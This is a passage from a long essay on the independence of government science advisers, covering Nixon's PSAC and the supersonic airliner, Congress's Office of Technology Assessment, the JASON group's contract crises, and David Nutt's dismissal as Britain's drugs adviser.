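In the cases that Primack and von Hippel studied, advisers directly contradicted officials only after the officials had named them and misreported their views. Most of the others kept quiet. Some feared that a more compliant adviser would replace them, and some thought an elected president was entitled to the last word. Primack and von Hippel considered the second argument absurd, because citizens also need the facts. They took the fear of being replaced more seriously, but thought that advisers tend to overestimate the influence they preserve by keeping quiet.

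### The supersonic airliner

The other public quarrel concerned a supersonic airliner that the government was paying Boeing to develop. Kennedy had committed the country to it in 1963, largely to compete with the Anglo-French Concorde, and by 1971 the government had spent nearly a billion dollars on it. An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave along its whole route, and people on the ground hear it as an explosion. Kennedy's proposal limited the pressure of this sonic boom to 1.5 pounds per square foot in cruising flight and 2 pounds during acceleration, and likened 2.5 pounds to thunder at close range. By 1969 the aircraft weighed more than twice the original target, and the expected pressures had risen to 2 pounds in cruising flight and 3.5 pounds during acceleration.

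The government already knew how people reacted to weaker sonic booms. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration had exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day, averaging 1.3 pounds per square foot, for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and about a quarter of the residents polled did not think they could learn to live with the noise.

Nixon ordered two reviews when he took office. A committee of senior officials conducted one, and its panels' reports were mostly unfavourable. For the other, Lee DuBridge, the science adviser, convened a group of outside experts under Garwin, a member of PSAC. Garwin's group recommended that the government end the development contracts and stop supporting the prototype. In September 1969 Nixon decided to continue, saying he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport. He was entitled to do so, since a technical panel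 cannot settle how much national prestige is worth. But his administration then tried to keep both sets of reports from Congress and the public.

DuBridge had privately agreed with the airliner's critics, writing in March 1969 that the government should not subsidise a device with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance". A year later he defended the project and told a congressman, "I am a soldier." His successor, Edward David, campaigned for it more actively. Rigden writes that PSAC's chairman publicly denounced the airliner, but this appears to be a mistake. Primack and von Hippel document that both of Nixon's PSAC chairmen spoke in favour of it.

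Congressional committees invited Garwin to testify after DuBridge mentioned his report in public. Garwin did not release the report, but he described how the aviation agency had weakened its specifications each time Boeing missed them. He also said that one supersonic airliner would make as much airport noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. He was comparing the airliner's 125 decibels of perceived noise with the limit of 108 for ordinary jets. Decibels are logarithmic, so a difference of 17 means about 50 times the sound power, although a listener would judge the noise only about three times as loud. Garwin then wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited members of Congress who supported the project.

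In December 1970 the Senate, which had always approved money for the supersonic airliner by wide margins, voted 52 to 41 against it, and Congress ended the project the following spring. Garwin's standing as a former confidential reviewer drew attention to his views, but he was one of many critics. William Shurcliff, a physicist who worked only from public information, had been running a citizens' campaign against the sonic boom from his home since 1967, and Primack and von Hippel thought he was perhaps the most effective scientist involved. Publication by itself had achieved little, since Congress approved that year's money even after Representative Henry Reuss forced the release of the officials' reports in the autumn of 1969. The votes changed in 1970, after the airliner had become an election issue and budgets had tightened.

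### *Soucie v. David*

Garwin's report was still secret when Congress cancelled the airliner. Reuss had asked for it, but DuBridge refused and told him in April 1970 that it would be wrong to think of the report as "highly critical". Gary Soucie of Friends of the Earth and Lloyd Tupling of the Sierra Club, two environmental groups, then sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request the records of a federal agency. The trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that the science office was part of the president's staff and the report was a presidential document.

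The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision in *Soucie v. David* in April 1971. Chief Judge David Bazelon accepted that an office whose only job was to advise the president might belong to his staff rather than count as an agency. But the science office also evaluated federal research programmes, a task Congress had first given to the National Science Foundation, and Congress expected to learn the results. This second function made the office an agency and the report one of its records. The government could still withhold advice and recommendations under an exemption that protects internal deliberation. It could withhold facts only if they were inseparable from that deliberation, or if another exemption applied.

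Judge Malcolm Wilkey agreed with the outcome but made the case for secrecy. He wrote that officials may give less honest advice if they expect the public to read it, and that the president has to answer for the decision. Bazelon's distinction between facts and advice partly addresses this concern, but the two are hard to separate in a report like Garwin's, because a statement that an aircraft is too loud contains both a measurement and a judgement.

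The courts never had to separate them, because David released the report in August 1971, after the airliner had been cancelled. Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report release moots Soucie v. David* (1971) reprints his letter, in which he said he wanted to dispel the impression that the government was hiding facts. He added that other reviews, which he did not name, had favoured continuing. The plaintiffs had won a useful precedent, but it applies only to advisory offices that have some duty besides advising the president, and the report came out too late to affect the votes.

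### Why Nixon abolished the committee

PSAC's members learned that the committee was being abolished in the autumn of 1972, at a meeting called to discuss how to improve their relations with the president. Stever arrived late and met the physicist Luis Alvarez coming out, who told him, "We've been fired." David resigned on 3 January 1973. On 26 January Nixon announced a reorganisation plan that abolished the Office of Science and Technology as well. Most of its work went to the National Science Foundation, which Stever directed, and its national security work went to the National Security Council and the Defense Department. Congress had 60 days to object but did not. One member of Congress told Stever that he supposed a president could organise his White House as he liked.

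PSAC's relations with the White House had been getting worse for years before Nixon abolished it. Kennedy's administration had enlarged the National Security Council's staff, which took over the defence questions on which PSAC had built its reputation. The science adviser's agenda spread to food, the environment and energy, where the answers were less clear and the politics harder. Johnson lost confidence in the scientists during the Vietnam War. The usual explanation for the abolition is that Nixon was punishing dissent, and Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* quotes a White House staffer asking, "Who in the hell do those science bastards think they are?" Stever calls punishing dissent an immediate reason, but thinks it simplistic to blame the missile dispute alone.

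David Beckler, who worked for the committee and wrote the guide to science advising cited earlier, thought that its changing membership also contributed to its decline. The early members were mostly physical scientists who had worked together during the Second World War and acted as a team. Beckler argued that officials came to see PSAC as a collection of specialists after it added social scientists, biomedical researchers and people from industry. The wider membership suited the committee's wider agenda, so it is hard to know how much the change contributed to the decline.

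A third explanation is that the White House had come to see PSAC as a lobby for research funding. The committee did publish reports on strengthening American science, particle accelerators and federal support for universities, subjects in which its members had an obvious interest. But Eisenhower remembered his scientists as one of the few groups in Washington that wanted to help the country rather than themselves. Federal support for basic research had also been falling in real terms since 1967, so any lobbying was not working. Stever ran an agency that depended on research budgets and would have been well placed to hear this complaint, but he does not include it among the reasons he gives.

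The timing is weak evidence against the view that Nixon abolished PSAC simply out of revenge. He left the committee alone for more than two years after the testimony of 1969 and 1970, and the plan of January 1973 also abolished the National Aeronautics and Space Council and the Office of Emergency Preparedness, neither of which had campaigned against his policies. But he may have been waiting until he had won re-election. When Stever told the president's aides that they still needed something like PSAC, they refused, although they were happy for him to continue scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union. Six months later they made him science adviser as well. The White House evidently still wanted some scientific advice, but not from a standing committee of outsiders. Years of declining use probably made PSAC easy to abolish, and the public dissent gave Nixon's staff a reason to want it gone.

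If testimony against missile defence led to the committee's abolition, its sitting members were punished largely for what other people had said. Many of the witnesses were former members and former science advisers, over whom the committee had no control.

### A technology office for Congress

Until the early 1970s, Congress mostly left science and technology to the executive branch. In the missile and airliner disputes, it had to rely on officials who withheld or slanted the evidence. Congress created the OTA in 1972 to get better advice of its own, and the office opened in late 1973. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of the OTA, explains how it worked in the Statecraft interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*.

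OTA's governing board had six senators and six representatives, balanced between the parties. Committee chairmen asked for studies, and the board had to approve them. At first contractors did most of the research and writing, but congressional staff found their reports too technical. A permanent staff of about 140 took over the writing, drawing on the contractors' work. Outside panels advised on individual studies. OTA's 1980 report on high-speed aircraft, including supersonic ones, had a panel from government agencies, the aerospace industry, public interest groups, financial institutions and universities. Some members plainly had a stake in the findings, but the mix made it harder for any one interest to control them. Blair counts peer review among the other strengths of the process.

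After its first assessment, the office stopped making recommendations. It set out several options and the likely consequences of each, and left the choice to Congress. In the 1980s it studied whether the electricity system would break down if Congress allowed more competition, and found that careful deregulation was technically feasible. During the debates over the Clean Air Act later that decade, its staff helped both parties by working out how particular provisions would affect individual states.

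The office had the power to subpoena documents but never used it. When an agency was slow to hand documents over, a board member who chaired a committee could apply pressure instead. The chairmen also defended their control of the agenda. Russell Peterson, the second director, drew up a list of long-term subjects he thought the office should study, and the board resisted because studying them would have left less time for the committees' own requests.

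The OTA produced about 750 reports in all and had a budget of $22 million in its last year, about $45 million in today's money, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative studies

The office's most disputed work concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a defence against Soviet nuclear missiles. It published a background paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, in 1984 and full assessments in 1985 and 1988. All three were critical, and the Reagan administration and Republicans in Congress received them very badly. Many saw them as partisan.

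Blair, who worked at the office at the time, denies this. Carter was addressing only whether the system would work, and Blair says the evidence was fairly clear that it would not work as first conceived. That is a fair defence of Carter's answer, but a weaker reply to critics who objected to the question, since a programme that cannot do everything its sponsors promise may still be useful as research or as a bargaining tool. A rule against recommendations could not prevent this kind of argument, because readers could draw their own conclusion from a finding that the system would fail.

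Blair does not think the missile studies were the main reason for the closure. The office kept its funding for seven years after the last of them. John Gibbons, who directed the office for much of the 1980s, warned in 2005 that a revived office would not be safe if its studies kept proving inconvenient to powerful interests.

### How Congress defunded the office

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, for the first time in 40 years, on a programme that included cuts to Congress's own staff. The office took up about 1 per cent of the legislative budget. Blair says that by closing it, the new majority could claim to have eliminated an entire agency with little loss. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, called the office a bureaucracy "made up largely of liberal Democrats" that often gave bad advice. He argued that members could get advice directly from scientists.

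Blair's explanation is less flattering to the office than political revenge, which makes it more believable from a former manager. The OTA served committee chairmen and had little support among ordinary members. After the election, about a third of the members were new and did not know what the office did, and its patrons had lost their chairs. Its reports also often came too late to be useful in a debate. The cuts were not aimed at the OTA alone, since Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lost 39 per cent of its staff between 1992 and 1998. Gingrich's comment about liberal Democrats does suggest that some Republicans also distrusted the OTA's politics.

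Members of Congress can always find a scientist to ask directly, as he proposed they should, but they often can't tell which of two eminent scientists to believe. Blair told a congressman in 2005 that he needed a "house inspector", someone independent who could judge the quality of all the competing advice.

No single body replaced the office. The Congressional Research Service summarises existing work, and the National Academies carry out longer studies. In 2019 the GAO set up a technology assessment team, which has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full substitute. Blair thinks it lacks the peer review and outside experts that gave the OTA its strength. Transformer reports that company briefings and privately funded fellowships now fill much of the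 gap on AI.

### Which protections failed

PSAC depended on the president, who appointed its members, controlled its reports and could dissolve it. Staggered four-year terms protected individual members from a president's change of mood, but not from the abolition of the whole committee. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, passed a few months before Nixon's plan, does not oblige a president to keep a committee. The science office had more protection, since a president could abolish it only if both houses of Congress let the plan stand, but no member of Congress was willing to make an issue of it. PSAC's present-day successor, PCAST, is similarly vulnerable because it exists only by executive order, according to *Public advocates, private advisors*.

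The OTA had nearly all the safeguards that PSAC lacked, including a founding statute, a board from both parties, outside panels with mixed membership and a practice of publishing its work. These protected individual studies quite well, but none of them guaranteed the next year's funding. Congress closed the office by withdrawing its funds, without having to repeal the statute or show that any report was wrong. Withdrawing funds can attract less attention than formal abolition, and a government can also do it to bodies it does not own. In 2002, for example, the Pentagon's research agency ended its contract with JASON, a group of defence scientists.

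Longer appropriations would have helped the office survive one bad year, though a later Congress could still have cancelled them. Wider support might have helped more, because neither body had many defenders outside the small group it served. When that group lost interest or power, few others in Washington thought the loss affected them. Blair proposes giving a revived office closer links with ordinary members of Congress, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, estimates that it would cost nearly $100 million a year. The 1972 Act that created the office is still in force, so Congress would only need to appropriate the money.

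## JASON: choosing its own members while depending on a sponsor

JASON is a group of defence scientists that has advised the US government on technical questions, many of them secret, since 1960. Its members elect one another, whereas presidents picked the members of PSAC and congressional leaders picked the board of the OTA. But JASON needs a government office to hold its contract, and Pentagon offices have twice nearly ended the group by withdrawing the contract, including in 2002.

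### How the group works

JASON began when some physicists got Pentagon money to spend the summer of 1960 learning about the military's problems. The name probably refers to the Greek hero who led the Argonauts, according to WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*. The group had 40 to 50 members in 2002 and has about 70 now. Most are academics with full-time jobs, and few publicly identify themselves as members. Biologists, chemists, computer scientists and engineers have since joined the physicists.

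A JASON study starts when a government agency brings the group a question and agrees to pay for an answer. Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002) describes a three-day meeting in Washington each spring to set the agenda, followed by six weeks of work in La Jolla, California. Roy Schwitters, a physicist and member, said the long summer session made JASON unlike a review committee, because people got to know each other while they worked together. By 2019 the group was set up to produce 10 to 15 studies a year. The agency that commissions a report owns it, as Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* explains.

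The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, handles JASON's administration. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a copy of a Pentagon notice from May 2026, lists the manager's duties, which include booking travel, hosting at least four meetings a year, writing study proposals and coordinating the final reports. The manager also looks after members' security clearances, some at the highest levels, and runs a secure facility for classified work, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026). The Pentagon planned to accept bids only from federally funded research centres and similar university-affiliated centres, because it wanted unbiased research. That rules out ordinary defence companies, which might have products to sell to the same agencies.

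The form of JASON's contract matters a great deal to the group's survival. Agencies commission each study through a separate "task order" under a master contract between the Pentagon and MITRE. An official quoted by Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, said this allows any government agency to commission JASON. It also means that no agency can commission a study if the master contract lapses.

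JASON's best protection is that it elects its own members. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) pointed out in 2020 that officials cannot skew a JASON study by appointing political allies, as FAS accused the Trump administration of doing on the Defense Business Board. Outside jobs also protect members, who keep their salaries if a study displeases a sponsor. But members still need security clearances, which the government can revoke, as it did Oppenheimer's. Sponsors also choose the questions, hold much of the information needed to answer them, and control publication.

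Self-election also carries a risk, because people often choose colleagues who resemble them. Kwak's account of cultural capture would apply to a group of eminent physicists as much as to a bank regulator.

### The Vietnam studies

In 1966 McNamara, the defence secretary, wanted to know whether the bombing of North Vietnam was working. JASON, which the Institute for Defense Analyses then managed, studied the question that summer with a group of scientists from Cambridge, Massachusetts. They concluded that the bombing had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's ability to fight in the South. The country had little industry to destroy, and most of its weapons came from the Soviet Union and China. Its forces in the South needed only a modest flow of supplies, which could travel by many routes.

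The scientists also proposed an alternative in which aircraft would scatter small mines and acoustic sensors across the infiltration routes from North Vietnam, including the trails through Laos. Other aircraft would pick up the sensors' signals and relay them to a control centre, which would send bombers to the right place. The scientists put the cost at about $800 million a year and expected the North Vietnamese to develop countermeasures. In September McNamara set up an organisation to build the system.

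Many of the scientists had hoped this electronic barrier would replace the bombing of North Vietnam. President Johnson expanded the bombing in 1967 anyway, and the military used the sensors to direct a heavy air campaign in Laos. Ann Finkbeiner, who wrote a history of the group, told NPR in the report WAMC published that the system did not work perfectly but laid the groundwork for modern electronic warfare.

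The public learned of the 1966 studies in June 1971, when newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war that McNamara had commissioned. Antiwar protesters then targeted JASON's members by name. In 1972 students occupied Columbia University's physics building, and demonstrators in Paris stopped Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate, from giving a lecture.

The protesters argued that the scientists shared responsibility for what the military did with their ideas, because they had volunteered to help and had designed a system for finding and killing people. The protesters also objected that secrecy had kept the scientists' colleagues and students from speaking out while doing so might still have made a difference. Members answered that the war would have gone on without them, and that someone trusted with secrets could at least tell McNamara the bombing was failing, which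 he was unlikely to hear from the officers in charge of it.

That is a good defence of the bombing assessment, which was accurate and unwelcome to McNamara. It works less well for the barrier, because the scientists had designed a weapon as well as judged a policy. They had offered the barrier as a substitute for the bombing, but could not hold the government to that exchange. Because their advice was secret, they also could not easily tell the public that officials had adopted the barrier without stopping the bombing. George Kistiakowsky, a leader of the 1966 study and Eisenhower's former science adviser, broke with the Pentagon over the war in 1968.

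Secret advice could also restrain the military. In 1967 Freeman Dyson, Steven Weinberg and two colleagues wrote a JASON report on whether the United States should use tactical nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia. They kept to military arguments and concluded that using the weapons would do the country more harm than good. Oppenheimer's committee had made a moral case against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and lost, so arguing on the generals' own terms made some sense. It is hard to know whether the report changed anyone's mind, since few people could read it for more than thirty years.

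### The 2002 dispute over membership

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, had funded much of JASON's work for about four decades. In late 2001 it insisted that the group accept three new members, two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. The demand came from DARPA's director, according to a newspaper report circulated by the mailing list Information Security News. JASON's members discussed the candidates, decided they did not meet the group's standards for distinction in research, and refused to admit them. DARPA then cancelled the contract.

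A DARPA spokesperson said JASON was weighted too much towards physics and had failed to adjust its priorities after the cold war. Schwitters called this "nonsense", pointing to the biologists, chemists, computer scientists and engineers the group had already recruited. Several members told Physics Today that DARPA really wanted some control over the group's agenda. The agency declined to discuss the membership dispute, so only JASON's side of the negotiations is on record.

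DARPA's complaint was plausible. JASON was founded by physicists and chose its own members, so it could well have been slow to bring in people who understood the internet industry, and an agency that pays for advice may reasonably ask for different expertise. But DARPA could have asked JASON to recruit more computer scientists and let the members choose them, or taken some of its questions elsewhere. Instead, it named three individuals and threatened the whole contract. This gave JASON a strong reason to refuse, because accepting them would have shown every later sponsor that it could negotiate over membership.

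On 27 March 2002, Representative Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, wrote to the leaders of two House defence committees to ask for money to reinstate JASON. He warned that letting DARPA choose members "would compromise the objectivity and independence of the group's advice". Congressional staff who followed science told Physics Today that many people saw DARPA's move as politically motivated.

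JASON found a new sponsor in the Pentagon's office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, which oversees the department's whole research programme. By mid-April the two were close to a contract worth somewhat less than DARPA's $1.5 million. JASON kept control of its membership. Its first subjects under the new sponsor were aerospace and fuel cells, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract*.

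Steven Koonin, JASON's chairman at the time, expected other agencies to bring the annual budget up to about $3.5 million. More than half would then come from customers that had no dispute with the group. Although JASON had changed offices, this money would still pass through the Pentagon's contract, the arrangement that had made it vulnerable before. If the Pentagon ended the contract, JASON could not simply keep working for the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies while it looked for another sponsor.

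### The 2019 cancellation

The master contract came up for renewal again in March 2019. The Pentagon had started work on a new five-year contract the previous November, invited bids, and planned to announce the winner in mid-March. On 28 March, three days before the old contract expired, it cancelled the competition. Washington Headquarters Services' letter to MITRE, *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011* (2019), cited a change in requirements. The Pentagon's research office, under Michael Griffin, now needed one study instead of several, so a contract for multiple studies did not make economic sense.

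Heather Babb, a Pentagon spokesperson, told Defense News that the department still wanted independent technical advice and was trying to get full value from taxpayers' money. The department might commission JASON for single studies, perhaps on electronic warfare, but other contractors could bid for them. Someone familiar with the programme told Defense One that JASON could not operate on one study a year. An existing order would pay for JASON's management until 30 April, after which it had no money.

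The official reason explains why Griffin's office might have wanted to spend less, but not why the Pentagon closed the route other agencies used to buy studies with their own money. The group cost a few million dollars a year, while the Pentagon was asking Congress for $104 billion for research and engineering. The Pentagon never explained why its needs had changed so late in the bidding.

Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists thought JASON's bluntness was the more likely reason. Its members "were offering the opposite of cheerleading", he told NPR, and the Pentagon may have decided to stop paying for that. He was speculating and did not identify a report that had angered Griffin. But he saw a pattern, because the Navy had recently closed its own research advisory committee.

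Others doubted that the Pentagon was losing much. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, told Defense News that cutting off scientific expertise was a problem, but that someone should find out who had commissioned the studies and whether policymakers could use them. A former intelligence official, who had come across one JASON study in more than a decade of work, thought its findings "didn't really represent reality" and saw no sinister motive in the decision. The evidence does not show whether Griffin's office was retaliating, economising or uninterested. The result for JASON was the same whatever the motive, because its sponsor controlled every other customer's access to the group.

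The Pentagon's termination of the contract became public at a congressional hearing on 9 April. Representative Jim Cooper, who chaired the House subcommittee on nuclear weapons and other strategic forces, asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty whether she knew about it. She ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA was trying to commission new JASON studies, and on 25 April it offered a temporary contract, as Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) reported. In June it awarded MITRE an eight-month, $5 million contract for three studies, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019).

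Members of both parties in the House and Senate wrote to the acting defence secretary on 3 May, asking him to help find JASON a long-term home. Aftergood thought it would be pointless to force an indifferent research office to keep sponsoring the group (*Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs*, 2019). Congress did more or less that in the defence act for 2020, which ordered the Pentagon to use JASON "on an ongoing basis" (quoted in ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2020).

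The Pentagon then requested no money for JASON in the following year's budget. The House added $3 million for the group's overheads, and the defence act for 2021 authorised it. NNSA extended its own contract for up to a year while the Pentagon worked to restore the old arrangement, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*. Early in 2021 the Pentagon signed a new master contract, worth up to $47 million, with MITRE, the only bidder. According to the award notice published by Defense Daily, the contract was under the acquisition office instead of the research office that had dropped JASON two years earlier.

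### Sponsor and workload in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon remains the main sponsor, and procurement records now list the research office as the body behind the contract. HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010* lists study subjects including satellite networks, cyber security, unconventional sensors, pulsed power and the ageing of plutonium. Orders had used up 98 per cent of the contract's original ceiling by March 2026, when the Pentagon decided to raise it, according to GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026).

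The Pentagon also extended the period in which agencies could order studies from 31 March to 27 August 2026, and in May it started looking for an organisation to manage JASON after August. A separate order worth up to $7 million pays for the group's management until February 2027, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026). This gives the staff some funding between contracts, which they did not have in 2019, but new studies still need a master contract.

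### One loyal customer or several

Having several customers saved JASON in 2019. NNSA stepped in because it wanted its own studies, a reason it would not have had if JASON had worked only for Griffin's office. PSAC had no comparable sponsor to turn to when Nixon lost interest. Having several customers should also make it easier for JASON to be frank, since a study that offends one agency puts only part of the group's income at risk.

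JASON had several customers before both crises, but they prevented neither. They could help only after the contract had gone, when the group had a few weeks' money left. Separate contracts with two or three agencies would protect JASON better than one contract shared by many agencies. They would cost more to administer, and each agency would have to accept some of the overheads that the Pentagon now covers. All the customers also belong to one government, so a president who wanted to silence the group could tell every agency to stop ordering studies, or withdraw the members' clearances.

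A single loyal customer can provide steady money and an official who reads the reports. DARPA was loyal to JASON for about forty years, but then a new director wanted different members. A group with one customer may also find it harder to show that its advice is honest. JASON's work on plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, illustrates this. In 2006 JASON concluded that most types of pit would last at least 100 years. In 2019 it urged the government in a two-page assessment to restore pit production "expeditiously", and NNSA, which wants to spend many billions of dollars making new pits, used the assessment to help justify its plans (Liang 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*).

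JASON wrote that assessment while it depended on a temporary NNSA contract to survive. *NNSA Deciding What to Pay JASON in New Contract* (Leone, 2019) reported that spring that the agency had not decided whether to drop the group when the contract ended. There is an innocent explanation for the report's brevity. NNSA (2020) wrote to a Senate subcommittee chairman that the full question was too large for one summer, so the agency, JASON and Senate staff had agreed to split it into phases. Nothing suggests that the members shaded their advice to please NNSA, but two pages left no room to show their reasoning, so a sceptical reader has little to rely on except their reputation. METR and other evaluators funded by donations depend on their donors rather than on a government customer.

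### What secrecy costs the public

Some of JASON's secrecy is unavoidable. A useful study of a warhead or a spy satellite will contain details that would help an enemy, and agencies would not share those details with scientists who might publish them. In return for secrecy, the scientists see evidence that almost no other outside adviser can. Most of their reports are classified or otherwise restricted.

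Secrecy has also held back ordinary science. In the early 1980s JASON's members worked out how to use a laser to correct for atmospheric blurring in telescope images. The Air Force wanted it for photographing satellites, and the government kept it classified until 1991, although French astronomers had published the same idea in 1985. Some members pushed hard for its release, according to a reader posting as murffy (2007) in an online discussion of Finkbeiner's book.

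Withholding a report is harder to defend when it is unclassified. In 2019 the Department of Agriculture refused to release a JASON report on estimating crop production. Its lawyers relied on the exemption for internal deliberations, which the court considered in *Soucie v. David*. DARPA used that exemption, along with arms export rules, to withhold an unclassified report called "Counterspace". An agency can therefore publish the studies that support its plans and withhold the rest, and JASON's members have no right to correct the impression this leaves. Secrecy also makes it hard to judge JASON itself. Outsiders cannot check whether the study that the former intelligence official dismissed was wrong or whether the official had misread it.

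NNSA went further with the latest plutonium study, which Congress had ordered in 2023–24 and JASON finished in March 2026. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the plans for new pits, requested the unclassified summary under the Freedom of Information Act. In July NNSA sent the group the two-page summary, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), with all the text blacked out, citing the exemption for internal deliberations. Summaries of the two earlier plutonium studies had been public. In *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), the group asked whether the agency was suppressing science that undercut its programme. On 7 August NNSA released the full summary but continued to withhold the main report.

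JASON found that the plutonium in American weapons "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes seen so far do not cast doubt on the weapons' present performance. The campaigners said this undermined the case for making new pits urgently. But JASON also recommended that NNSA establish the ability to make pits, in case ageing causes problems later. NNSA had blacked out the whole summary, hiding both the findings that critics could use against its programme and the advice that supported it.

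## David Nutt's dismissal from Britain's drugs advisory council

David Nutt, a British psychiatrist who studies how drugs affect the brain, had more freedom than JASON's members, who cannot publish a report that their sponsor wants to withhold. He chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), which published its main reports, and he also wrote and lectured as a professor. In October 2009 the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him over a lecture. The dispute led the government to set out in one short document, for the first time, the duties of ministers and their outside scientific advisers to each other.

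### A council that ministers must consult

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sorts illegal drugs into three classes, which set the maximum penalties. In 2009 possession carried up to seven years in prison for a class A drug, five for class B and two for class C. Under section 2 of the Act, the Home Secretary must consult the council before asking Parliament to reclassify a drug, but need not follow its advice. Nixon, by contrast, could stop asking PSAC for advice whenever he liked.

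The Act also requires the council to advise ministers, even without being asked, on any measures it thinks necessary, "whether or not involving alteration of the law". The council's job has therefore always included recommending policy as well as reporting facts about drugs.

The Home Secretary must appoint at least 20 members and chooses the chair. According to the ACMD's *Annual Report* for 2009–10, members normally served three-year terms and received no pay. The Home Office supplied the secretariat and spent £152,000 that year on members' expenses, meetings and research.

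### Cannabis, ecstasy and horse riding

The quarrel began over cannabis. In 2007, a few years after the government had moved the drug from class B to class C, ministers asked the council to review its classification because the public was worried about a stronger form called skunk. The council found a probable but weak causal link between cannabis and psychotic illness, and recommended leaving the drug in class C. In 2008 Jacqui Smith, then Home Secretary, accepted 20 of the council's 21 recommendations but moved cannabis back to class B. She cited public perception and the needs of the police, and said she had to "err on the side of caution".

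The council had commissioned a poll of about 1,000 people. Smith had majority support for the higher class, with 58 per cent wanting cannabis in class A or B. But 68 per cent wanted the penalty for possession to stay at the class C level or be removed, and only about a quarter wanted longer sentences for possession.

In January 2009, while the council was reviewing ecstasy, a class A drug, Nutt published *Equasy* in the *Journal of Psychopharmacology*. The paper describes an addiction that kills about ten people a year in Britain and causes a serious injury about once every 350 exposures, then reveals that the addiction is horse riding. Nutt wanted readers to ask why society tolerates some risks and punishes others. He later explained that newspapers had made ecstasy look more dangerous than it was. In the 1990s, Scottish newspapers had reported 26 of 28 deaths involving ecstasy, but only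 one of 265 involving paracetamol.

Smith telephoned Nutt on 9 February, during a clinic. He described the call in a letter to a parliamentary committee, and the blog Mark Reckons quoted the letter in *Professor David Nutt's account of events regarding #NuttSack* (2009). Smith told him that parents of children harmed by ecstasy had complained, that it made no sense to compare an illegal drug with a legal activity, and that he should apologise. She also asked whether he was a "legaliser". Nutt said he was not, and apologised to any families he had upset. The council later recommended class B for ecstasy, but the government kept it in class A.

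Smith could have made the better complaint that Nutt appeared to have already made up his mind about ecstasy, because he published a paper playing down its dangers while the council he chaired was halfway through reviewing the drug. The council had made much the same complaint about ministers in January 2008, when its previous chairman, Michael Rawlins, wrote to the prime minister that ministers were prejudging the cannabis review they had requested.

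### The lecture and the dismissal

In July 2009 Nutt gave a lecture at King's College London for the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, a charity, which published an edited version, *Estimating drug harms*, on 29 October (Nutt, 2009). It presented a ranking of 20 substances that Nutt and three colleagues had published in *The Lancet* in 2007. They had scored each drug from 0 to 3 on nine measures, three each for physical harm, dependence and social harm. Heroin and cocaine ranked as the most harmful. Alcohol was fifth, tobacco ninth, cannabis 11th, LSD 14th and ecstasy 18th, according to the centre's summary. LSD and ecstasy were both class A drugs.

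Such a ranking depends on values as well as measurements, because someone has to decide how much weight to give health care costs relative to the risk of an overdose. Nutt called the nine-part scheme "arbitrary" but sensible, and suggested that the public should help set the weights in future.

He also disputed Smith's reasoning on cannabis. The council estimated that people who smoked cannabis were about 2.6 times as likely as others to have a psychotic-like experience, whereas tobacco smokers were 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. It also estimated that preventing one episode of schizophrenia would mean stopping about 5,000 men in their early twenties from ever using cannabis. Nutt argued that raising a drug's class as a precaution misleads people about the evidence and probably devalues it. On ecstasy, he said there was little doubt that the scientists had "won the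 intellectual argument".

Johnson, who had succeeded Smith in June, dismissed Nutt the day after publication. In his letter, quoted in *Stephen Ginn on David Nutt being sacked* (Ginn, 2009), he accused Nutt of going beyond the evidence and "lobbying for a change in government policy".

### Where advice becomes campaigning

Johnson told the House of Commons that a chairman's role was "to advise rather than criticise" policy, according to The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*. On this view, the council had given its advice, ministers had accepted most of it, and Parliament could endorse or reject their decisions. An adviser who then attacked the decision in public would make it harder to believe that his future advice was impartial. The Conservative opposition supported the dismissal, as did the think tank Civitas. Its *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor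 Nutt's Resignation?* (2009) did not accept that Johnson had suppressed anyone's freedom of expression.

Johnson also complained that Nutt had started a debate in the national media without warning the Home Office. Evan Harris, a Liberal Democrat MP, accused Johnson of misleading Parliament about this. Johnson then conceded that officials had known in advance about both the horse-riding paper and the lecture, according to Lib Dem Voice's *Alan Johnson rejects Evan Harris' claim that he misled MPs over Nutt* (2009). But he said nobody had told him the charity would publish the lecture three months later.

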